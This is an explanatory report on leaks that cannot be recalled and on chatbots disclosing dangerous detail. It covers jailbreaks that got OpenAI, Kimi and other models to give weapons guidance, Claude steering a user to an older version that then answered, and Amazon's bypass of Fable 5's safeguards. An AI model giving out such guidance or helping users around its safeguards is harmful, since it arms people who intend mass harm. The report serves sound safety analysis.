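| Password | Yes | A few minutes for each account that uses it | Until the owner changes it everywhere |
| API key | Yes | Minutes to days, because programs that rely on it stop working | Until the owner revokes it |
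| Phone number | Yes | Some hours or days of updating accounts and telling contacts | Until the person gives it up |
| Home address | Only by moving | Often thousands of dollars, and perhaps a job or school | As long as the person lives there |
| Trade secret | No, except by inventing something else | Possibly the whole cost of the original research | Until competitors would have worked it out anyway |
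| Health record | No | Not applicable | From weeks to a lifetime, depending on the condition |
| Genome | No | Not applicable | For life, and partly for the lives of relatives |

Changing a leaked password or phone number is easy, but it protects someone only if they remember everywhere they used the old one. Many people use one password for their email, their bank and a shop they have forgotten about. Giving up a phone number may also create a new risk, because phone companies reassign numbers and the next owner may receive login codes meant for the previous one.

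The harm from an address depends almost entirely on who has it. Dennis the plumber publishes his, while a woman hiding from a violent former partner may have to leave hers the night it gets out. She can replace it, but moving is so hard for her that calling an address replaceable would be misleading. Once she has moved, the old address is nearly harmless, unlike a diagnosis that still applies to her.

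Most of the harm from a leaked trade secret comes when a competitor learns it. Deleting the document won't make the competitor's engineers forget that a cheaper catalyst works. But technical secrets go out of date, so a formula worth millions this year may be worth little in ten years, when the industry has moved to something else.

A genome is the worst item in the table because it can become more revealing after it leaks. A geneticist may find in 2040 that a variant recorded in 2026 predicts early dementia, and anyone with the file could then check whether the person has it. The person's children each share half of that genome, so the leak partly exposes them too, even if they were born after it.

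Laws can make leaked information less useful even when it can't be changed, as with a person's genome. A 2008 American law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, forbids health insurers and most employers to use people's genetic information against them. But it doesn't cover life insurance, and it doesn't help a relative who learns something she didn't want to know. Someone turned down for a job also has to find out that her genetic information was the reason before she can use the law.

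An American whose Social Security number leaks usually can't get a new one, but she can freeze her credit for free by asking the credit agencies to stop releasing her file. Most lenders won't open an account without seeing the file, so a freeze makes it much harder for a thief to borrow in her name. He can still use the number in other ways, such as filing a false tax return.

### Getting copies deleted or returned

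When nobody can make the information useless, the remaining remedies depend on the people who hold it. The easiest step is usually to remove it from search results. A Claude user can switch off the link to her shared chat, then use Google's tool for outdated results to speed up the removal. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* explains that Google cannot remove the page itself. The page may also still appear in other search engines.

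Disabling the original link is more effective than delisting it, because it also stops people who saved the address, but it doesn't delete any copies they made. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, someone who replies to a shared conversation gets a copy in their own chat history, which remains after the person who shared it deletes the link. OpenAI controls both accounts, so this is a product decision rather than a technical limit. There is a case for keeping the copy, since it also contains whatever the recipient added, but it means that a recipient can keep private information without taking a screenshot or even intending to.

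A takedown request asks a website to delete the copy it hosts. This can work quickly when the host cooperates, as the Wayback Machine did in Graham's account, but the person making the request has to know that the copy exists and has to make a separate request to each host. Copyright law can help her, because she may own the words she typed into the chatbot. But copyright protects wording, not facts, so a website that deletes her message about her epilepsy can still publish, in its own words, that she has epilepsy.

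Courts have more power over recipients they can identify. In American lawsuits, for example, each side has to give the other large numbers of documents, and lawyers sometimes include a confidential letter to their client by mistake. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, once they tell the other side, it must promptly return, destroy or set aside the letter and any copies. The recipients must not use the letter until a judge has settled any dispute about whether it is protected. If they had already passed it on, they must take reasonable steps to get it back.

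The lawyers who made the mistake have to act promptly too. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence keeps the letter protected if the disclosure was accidental and the letter's owner took reasonable care to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The two sides often agree in advance to return such documents whatever the circumstances. Such an agreement normally binds only the two sides, so careful lawyers ask the judge to turn it into an order, which can also protect the letter in other American court cases.

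Such an order is the closest thing to a successful recall in ordinary legal practice. The recipients are known, they are lawyers who would risk their careers by disobeying, and the letter was valuable mainly as evidence, which a judge can forbid them to use. Like changing a password, the order makes the disclosed information less useful, but it doesn't make the other side forget what they read. If the letter said that the client would settle for $2 million, they would find it hard to negotiate as though he might hold out for $5 million.

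None of these conditions holds for a leak to the public. A court can still forbid people to publish stolen information, even if it doesn't know who they are. The High Court in Dublin made such an order after criminals stole patients' files from Ireland's health service in May 2021. The order was unlikely to deter the criminals, who were already committing a serious crime, but it gave websites and newspapers a strong reason not to spread the files. Such an order is probably most useful for containing a leak while only a few people have the information.

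A quick warning also helps under trade secret law. In the United States, someone who receives a secret by accident can become liable for using it if he knew, or had reason to know, about the mistake before he acted in reliance on the secret, for instance by building a factory. A company that notices its formula has gone to the wrong customer should therefore tell the customer immediately. If the formula has become generally known, no court order can make it secret again, and the company can only seek money from whoever was at fault.

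European law adds a duty to contact those who already hold copies. Suppose the epilepsy patient's insurer had accidentally published her file, and she had a right to have it erased. Article 17(2) of the GDPR would require the insurer to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using the data that she wants their links and copies erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. If the insurer had instead sent the file to particular recipients, Article 19 would require it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. She could also ask the insurer who the recipients were.

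Both articles require the insurer to notify others but don't make it responsible for deleting their copies. Each recipient then has to decide whether it must erase its own. A hospital's marketing contractor probably would have to. A newspaper might rely on freedom of expression, and a university might refuse if erasing the file would seriously damage its research. The man who saw her record on his screen could keep the screenshot for years without breaking the GDPR, which doesn't cover what people do with data for purely personal purposes. That exemption wouldn't cover posting the picture publicly.

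Removing identifying details can protect people but also make these rights harder to use. If a woman asks the ShareChat researchers to delete a conversation about her, they can't search for her name because their software removed it. She could help by quoting the conversation, but if a friend typed her secrets into a chatbot, she may never have seen it.

Newer copies may also be in a model rather than on a website. OpenAI accepts requests from people with or without an account to keep their information out of ChatGPT's answers. Such a request may stop ChatGPT from repeating the information, but removing it from a model's weights is a different and harder task. A person who has already made a request to Google has to make a separate one for each assistant that might give out the same facts.

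### How much protection comes from being hard to find?

Deleting every copy may be unnecessary if hardly anyone can find the ones that remain. The US Supreme Court called this kind of protection "practical obscurity" in a 1989 decision. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a businessman, Charles Medico, arguing that he had little privacy to protect because his arrests and convictions would already be in public court files. The court disagreed because hardly anyone would visit courthouses around the country to collect the same facts, and a single summary from the FBI would have removed that protection.

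The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar view in *Google Spain* in 2014. A Spanish newspaper had printed two short notices in 1998 about an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, searches for his name still brought them up. The court held that Google could have to remove such links from searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and kept them on its website. It reasoned that search results let anyone assemble a detailed profile of a person that would otherwise be very hard to compile. The outcome may differ for politicians, because the public has more reason to know about them.

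Delisting leaves the information where it was, and people can still find the notices by searching for words other than the person's name. It offers protection because someone looking into another person's past, such as a landlord or a first date, usually types in the name, reads the first page of results and stops. They are unlikely to go through the archives of a Barcelona newspaper. Delisting did little to hide Costeja González's debts, since the case made them famous, but it can work well for someone whose request never reaches a court.

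By the same reasoning, OpenAI's response was more useful than the number of surviving copies suggests. Before Google dropped the chats, an employer could have found one by searching for a job applicant's name and town. Afterwards, the employer would have needed to know about the archive and how to search it. There seem to be no figures for how many people read the chats before and after, but delisting probably prevented most casual discoveries. Someone embarrassed about a message to an ex-girlfriend may have little to fear beyond someone they know finding it by chance.

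But practical obscurity depends on searching being expensive, and searching has become much cheaper since 1989. The averages that Yan and colleagues report imply that the conversations in ShareChat contain at most about 825 million tokens. Assuming a small language model costs ten cents per million tokens, a program could read all of them for about $80. Reading only what the users typed, where most personal details would be, would cost about $9. ShareChat has had names removed, but a raw copy of the same size would cost no more to read.

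For that price, a program could search for more than a name. It could find everyone who mentions both a debt and an employer, for example. Courthouse files were obscure partly because a clerk couldn't search them by meaning. The researcher at julian-b.xyz says he can now search his collection at any time for companies whose employees may have disclosed something sensitive.

Easy search matters most to people threatened by a determined or systematic opponent. Among the archived conversations, Digital Digging found one in which someone in an Arabic-speaking country asked ChatGPT to write a story attacking the president, with enough context to identify the user. A security service could look for such people even though the conversations are absent from Google. It could download the collection once and search it again each time it acquired a new list of suspects.

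Delisting is still worth doing for that writer, because it may keep the chat from neighbours and from officials who weren't looking for it. But it protects him much less than the person with the embarrassing message, and it is least likely to stop the reader he most needs to fear. AI assistants may weaken delisting further, even for ordinary people, because an assistant researching someone for a landlord can look past the first page of results.

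## What dangerous technical detail have chatbots given out before they were fixed?

A customer can complain if an assistant shows their file to a stranger, but when a chatbot explains how to make a poison, usually only the user and the developer can know about it, and the user wanted the answer. The public record therefore comes mostly from AI companies, their employees, and testers who tried to get such answers themselves. Good evidence shows that widely used chatbots have given out material that experts consider dangerous, but there is much less evidence about who else received it and why they asked.

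### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. The questions came from around the world after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in summer 2025, according to *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026). OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). That probably makes the danger smaller, since a poisoner usually threatens a few people rather than the millions a contagious disease can.

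Some of the users received patiently explained instructions that a high school student could follow. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". The published accounts don't give the number of exchanges the experts described this way.

Mediafax's *WSJ: ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice* describes a few of the exchanges, which it dates to early 2026. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions to a user who asked how to prepare ricin, a potent toxin. The same user mentioned killing their parents.

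OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers users to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. No US federal rule requires AI companies to report people who ask how to hurt or kill others.

If the user who mentioned their parents meant it, banning the account left that person with the instructions they had already read, but the police might have been able to step in. However, a company that reported everyone who asked about poisons would send the police after crime novelists and anxious parents, and might make the few serious cases harder to spot.

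Nobody has established whether these hundreds of ChatGPT users intended to poison anyone. Pearl thinks the Journal's report strongly implies that they were ordinary users, not safety testers. Other people asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and Mediafax reports that people familiar with those exchanges said it was unclear whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots. The same doubt may apply to the ChatGPT users. It is also unclear how many of them received a usable answer and whether any tried to follow it.

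By 2024, OpenAI's own tests had shown that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. In summer 2025, the company rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but that OpenAI lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives had told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

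This makes the problem quite different from the bug that mixed up ChatGPT subscribers in 2023, which engineers could find and remove. OpenAI wanted the model to keep its general ability to explain biology, and the fault was in which biology questions it would answer. If Mediafax has the dates right, ChatGPT was still giving dangerous answers months after staff began to notice them.

In one case, police arrested a 35-year-old doctor in the Indian state of Gujarat, alleging that he was plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to make ricin. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. In the same article, republished by The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), OpenAI said that, going by public reports, he had asked for information already available online, which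 may well be true.

Dangerous people may also ask questions that look harmless. Pearl cites a Times report that members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Even a strict filter for weapons questions would probably have let their question through. Pearl suspects that a good book would have helped them just as much.

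### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic gave a more detailed account of real users in a September 2026 report on misuse of its models. The report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", as CBS News reports in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Much of the same research could also help develop a vaccine.

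Anthropic itself decided which work looked dangerous, banned the accounts, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It also shared findings with government authorities and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Telling the authorities gave them a chance to investigate the scientists' work, which a ban alone would not have done.

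One of the scientists exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers kept this person from using its more capable models. The weaker models helped mostly with data analysis and study design, and Anthropic estimates that they provided only limited uplift.

In another case, from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that also connected to other companies' models, some with weaker safeguards, so the user may still have gotten the help from another model. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator later came back under new identities.

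Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts that might be of concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. That is a tiny number compared with everything people use Claude for, but it includes only what Anthropic's monitoring detected. The company was again unsure whether these people meant any harm.

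### How often testers got dangerous answers

*ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (NBC News, 2025) describes how reporters used a single jailbreak on several OpenAI models and collected hundreds of answers, including instructions for homemade explosives and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

| OpenAI model | Share of harmful requests answered | Number of tests |
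|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, combined | 97.2% | 243 of 250 |
| o4-mini | 93% | Not published |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | Not published |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0 of 20 |

These rates cover several kinds of harmful request, including a question about committing bank fraud among NBC's examples, so 97.2% isn't the rate for weapons questions alone. The zero for GPT-5 is encouraging but comes from only 20 tests. A model that complied with one harmful request in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

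GPT-5's result didn't apply to everyone who thought they were using it, because ChatGPT switched users to GPT-5-mini after a certain number of messages. GPT-5-mini answered about half of the harmful requests, which is one reason to test the whole service and not just its best model. NBC also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok with questions about weapons, and all refused.

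Nine months later, researchers at Cisco, an American networking and security company, had more success with other companies' models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and got information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation, with success rates ranging from 8% to 88%. The Next Web's report doesn't give the number of attempts per model, so the number of successes is unknown.

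Even the lowest rate, 8%, may offer little protection against a patient user, who would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. However, the developer may notice the failed attempts and ban the user first. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

Cisco and NBC used different methods and probably counted different answers as successes, so these two sets of tests don't show that Claude or Gemini became less safe between October 2025 and July 2026.

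### How dangerous the answers were

A success rate only measures how often a model complied. To check the quality of the answers, NBC asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten that gpt-oss-120b had given about biological weapons. Many of the individual steps appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources, and Batalis thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

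The New York Times collected more than a dozen conversations from experts who test chatbots, some of them for AI companies. One of the experts was David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the American government on biological threats. A chatbot he was testing before its launch explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment, then described how to release the pathogen in a large public transport system and avoid being caught. Relman was so shaken that he went out for a walk. He could not name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement.

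Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research, which searches the web at length, for a protocol to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The tool produced 8,000 words. The scientist thought some of the answer was wrong but that it could still have significantly helped someone who meant harm.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the proposed ways to spread disease "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who has worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists plan an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could follow such instructions and compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch. He was more concerned about experienced people with access to AI.

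Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats weren't detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged some of them harmless because the information was already public. The companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the experts the Times consulted also disagreed with one another. Part of the dispute is over whether such answers make anyone more able to cause harm, which a transcript can't show.

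The evidence is weaker still for Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got two Kimi models to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reports that Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi also offered unrequested ideas on other harmful subjects. Neither that account nor Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* gives a success rate, and Mint adds that Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would work. Moonshot said its models had refused a high proportion of such requests in its own tests. Both companies could be right, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken.

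### Why a successful test is not an attack

These testers all proved that a chatbot could disclose dangerous information, but they didn't show that anyone dangerous had received it. Relman, for example, had spent his career trying to prevent such attacks, and he told the company about the chatbot's answer.

A person with worse intentions might never have asked the same questions, might have given up after the third refusal, or might not have known which parts of a partly wrong answer to trust. Multiplying NBC's 97.2% by the number of people who downloaded the model therefore wouldn't show how many people it helped to build a weapon. That calculation would also require knowing how many people wanted one and what they asked, and developers don't have the logs for downloaded models.

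The published transcripts are also selected examples. The Times doesn't report how many conversations its experts had to get them, and people who test chatbots for a living will naturally share the most alarming ones.

But the lack of a known victim doesn't prove safety either. Someone who used a chatbot's answer to prepare an attack would have good reason to hide it. The Journal's findings make the lack of reports even less reassuring, because outsiders learned about those users only after employees and others talked to reporters, up to a year after the questions began.

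Relman tested the product before its public release, when a fix can help most. A good enough safeguard could have kept that answer from every ordinary user. The company added some safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient.

### Fixes that left other versions open

Several of these faults remained unfixed long after the developer heard about them. After OpenAI asked in August 2025 for reports of vulnerabilities, NBC sent the company its findings. When NBC published them in October, OpenAI still didn't appear to have fixed the problem in several of the models, so NBC kept the wording of its prompt secret.

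In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got ChatGPT to help him plan how to assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The instructions were accurate, and a colleague took the unassembled materials to a White House meeting as a demonstration. Nearly three years later, the Times used a well-known kind of jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of the same virus again. In between, OpenAI had released several new models, and its most prominent critics had shown the problem to the American government.

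A fix to the newest model may also leave older, unfixed ones available. Esvelt said that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the Times asked about the same microbe, Claude refused and suggested continuing with an earlier version, which then described the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage to a crop. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company offered the older model on purpose, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. That is a reasonable general policy, but in this case it undid the fix, because the information remains available until every version users can access withholds it.

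Google gave a similar reply about the virus protocol, saying its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. The Times mentions a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026 and wrote again a week later. According to Mindgard, Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Moonshot's internal review was still under way at the end of September.

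Kimi is an open-weight model, so a faster reply could have led to an earlier fix in Moonshot's own service, but not in copies that people had already downloaded. The two gpt-oss models that NBC tested are also open-weight.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic controlled every public copy of Claude Fable 5, and the model's withdrawal in June 2026 was by far the fastest large withdrawal in this record. It is therefore the best available test of how much a fast withdrawal can achieve.

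Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and considered the matter serious enough to restrict both models under its export control powers.

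Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

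The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a small program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model was still answering just before 9.58 p.m. Eastern time, but the next attempt, at 9.59 p.m., failed. Anthropic therefore cut off his access about 4 hours and 38 minutes after receiving the order. Other customers may have lost theirs earlier or later.

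That is very quick for a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the exposure window had begun with the release on 9 June, more than three days earlier. Most of that time passed before the order arrived, so shutting the model down within a minute of the order would have shortened the window only slightly.

Anthropic disagreed with the government about the danger, saying that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

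Anthropic ran this test itself and wanted its product back on sale. It didn't publish the prompts it gave the weaker models, so readers can't tell whether those prompts revealed where the flaw was, which would have made writing a demonstration easier. Still, other researchers who had the Amazon report could check the claim, and Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by making a false one while negotiating with the government.

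The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after Willison lost access. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested. The figure applies only to this technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests than the old one.

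When the classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could produce the same exploit demonstration. The new classifier would therefore do little to keep that code from anyone determined to get it, and its value is in limiting access to capabilities that only the stronger model has.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score the severity of a jailbreak. The proposed score is based on how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start adding protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. None of the measures covers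 whether anyone could make the information useless after its release, although that affects how much harm each hour of delay could do.

Shutting down Fable 5 could not recall anything it had already given out. Amazon's researchers still had the list of vulnerabilities and the code. Anyone else who had found the same bypass between 9 and 12 June would also still have what the model gave them, and would have learned from the shutdown that it was worth keeping.

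It could stop Fable 5 from giving new answers while Anthropic built the classifier. If the bypass had been more dangerous, that could have prevented a lot of harm. In this case it probably prevented very little, because Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout. Willison even received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

Anthropic could also have looked for people who already had such answers. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and the records from the model's first day were only 22 days old when the model returned. A search might have shown whether anyone outside Amazon had used the technique, and for which software. Anthropic could then have warned that software's maintainers, who could have repaired the vulnerability and made the exploit useless wherever the repair was installed. Anthropic's two posts don't mention such a search.

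When a model gives out a method for making a toxin, nobody can repair the human body the way a developer can patch software. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor in biology, with capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

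## How much does a dangerous answer add, and can the danger be reduced afterwards?

Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities found nowhere else is a claim about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than with the other sources available to them. An accurate and alarming answer provides no uplift if the person who asked already had the same information in a textbook. If most dangerous answers were like that, being unable to recall them would hardly matter.

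### Compared with what?

Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harmful project. Ten would succeed with a search engine and a library, and 14 would succeed if they also had a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is four extra successes per 1,000 attempts, which makes success 1.4 times as likely. Even if all 14 used the chatbot heavily, an investigator who blamed it for every success would overstate its effect by a factor of 3.5.

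The result also depends on what the model is compared with. When Anthropic judged Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, it counted weaker AI models among the tools people already had. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to withdraw one model, since a user who loses it can switch to another. But if five chatbots all explain the same dangerous step, each developer can truthfully say that its chatbot provides no uplift over the other four. Together, the five may still help people who would otherwise have had only a library. To measure how much chatbots have added to the danger overall, researchers have to compare them with an internet without chatbots.

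In their replies to the New York Times, the AI companies raised two objections to any claim of uplift. They said that the information may already be public and that having the text does not make someone able to act on it. Futurism quotes Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic on the "enormous difference" between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act.

Many biosecurity experts answer that finding the right facts takes most of the work. A library holds the right page among thousands that are wrong, outdated or irrelevant, and a beginner can't tell which is which. A good laboratory supervisor helps largely by choosing the method, putting the steps in order and working out why an attempt failed. If a chatbot does this, its help may be new even if every fact in its answer is public. David Relman, the microbiologist who tested an unreleased chatbot, said it was "answering questions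 that I hadn't thought to ask it".

Instructions that look excellent to a reviewer may be useless to someone who has never worked in a lab, so to measure how much they help, evaluators have to watch beginners try to follow them.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices.

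Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method, then pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
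| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |

On the main measure, the group with AI models did slightly worse, but the difference was one person, which is too small to mean anything. The ratio between the groups was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

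Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that the help has some positive effect. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been, because the researchers turned to this model only after completion rates came out so low. The gain also doesn't seem to compound across tasks. Three tasks at 1.42 each would multiply to about 2.9, but the estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32, perhaps because the few people able to finish everything would have done well on each task anyway.

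The AI models also seemed to help modestly in other ways. Participants with AI models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk, according to a post by one of the trial's leaders published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Their surprise shows how far people had been inferring practical ability from test scores. But even a large uplift in the laboratory wouldn't translate directly into attacks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only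 a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Skill that a document doesn't contain

One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known version of this argument, applied to nuclear bombs. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they had developed their judgement over years of work beside experienced colleagues. Countries that followed the United States also needed years to build a first bomb, even with help. The Soviet Union took about four years after the war, despite having detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

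MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons designers stopped designing and retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, even with every document still in the archives. The same argument makes chatbot disclosures that can't be recalled somewhat less worrying, because keeping a copy of the text doesn't by itself give someone the ability to do what it describes.

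How much protection tacit knowledge offers depends on which skills a harmful project needs. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) divide tacit knowledge into what experts could write down but rarely do, muscle memory, and practices that a group holds collectively. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. In their view, the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills.

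The cell culture result fits their view. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard, since it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Still, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, so there was a substantial barrier, whatever its cause.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that poor manual skill only partly explained the participants' failures. They reread the participants' notebooks and conversations from a task in which people had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original records suggested that 56 people with AI models had chosen the right pieces and only 12 of them had then succeeded, a success rate of 21% for the manual work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56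 had ordered several pieces and used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so that rate may have been as high as 41%.

Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, but the models gave bad advice and participants didn't know enough to notice. The trial used the best models available in summer 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, which is the main reason not to rely on the 5.2% today.

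Better models could also weaken the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. A beginner can photograph a failed experiment, ask what went wrong, try again and send another photograph. This would pass on much of the knowledge that experts could write down but don't, and practice would build the muscle memory. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI models never uploaded a picture. But those who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so coaching may help less than expected, or people may first need to learn how to use a model as a coach.

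Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the claim that newer models would produce more uplift remains a prediction, though a reasonable one.

### Tests on paper and on screen

Studies done entirely on computers find much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models outscored experts without them on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them.

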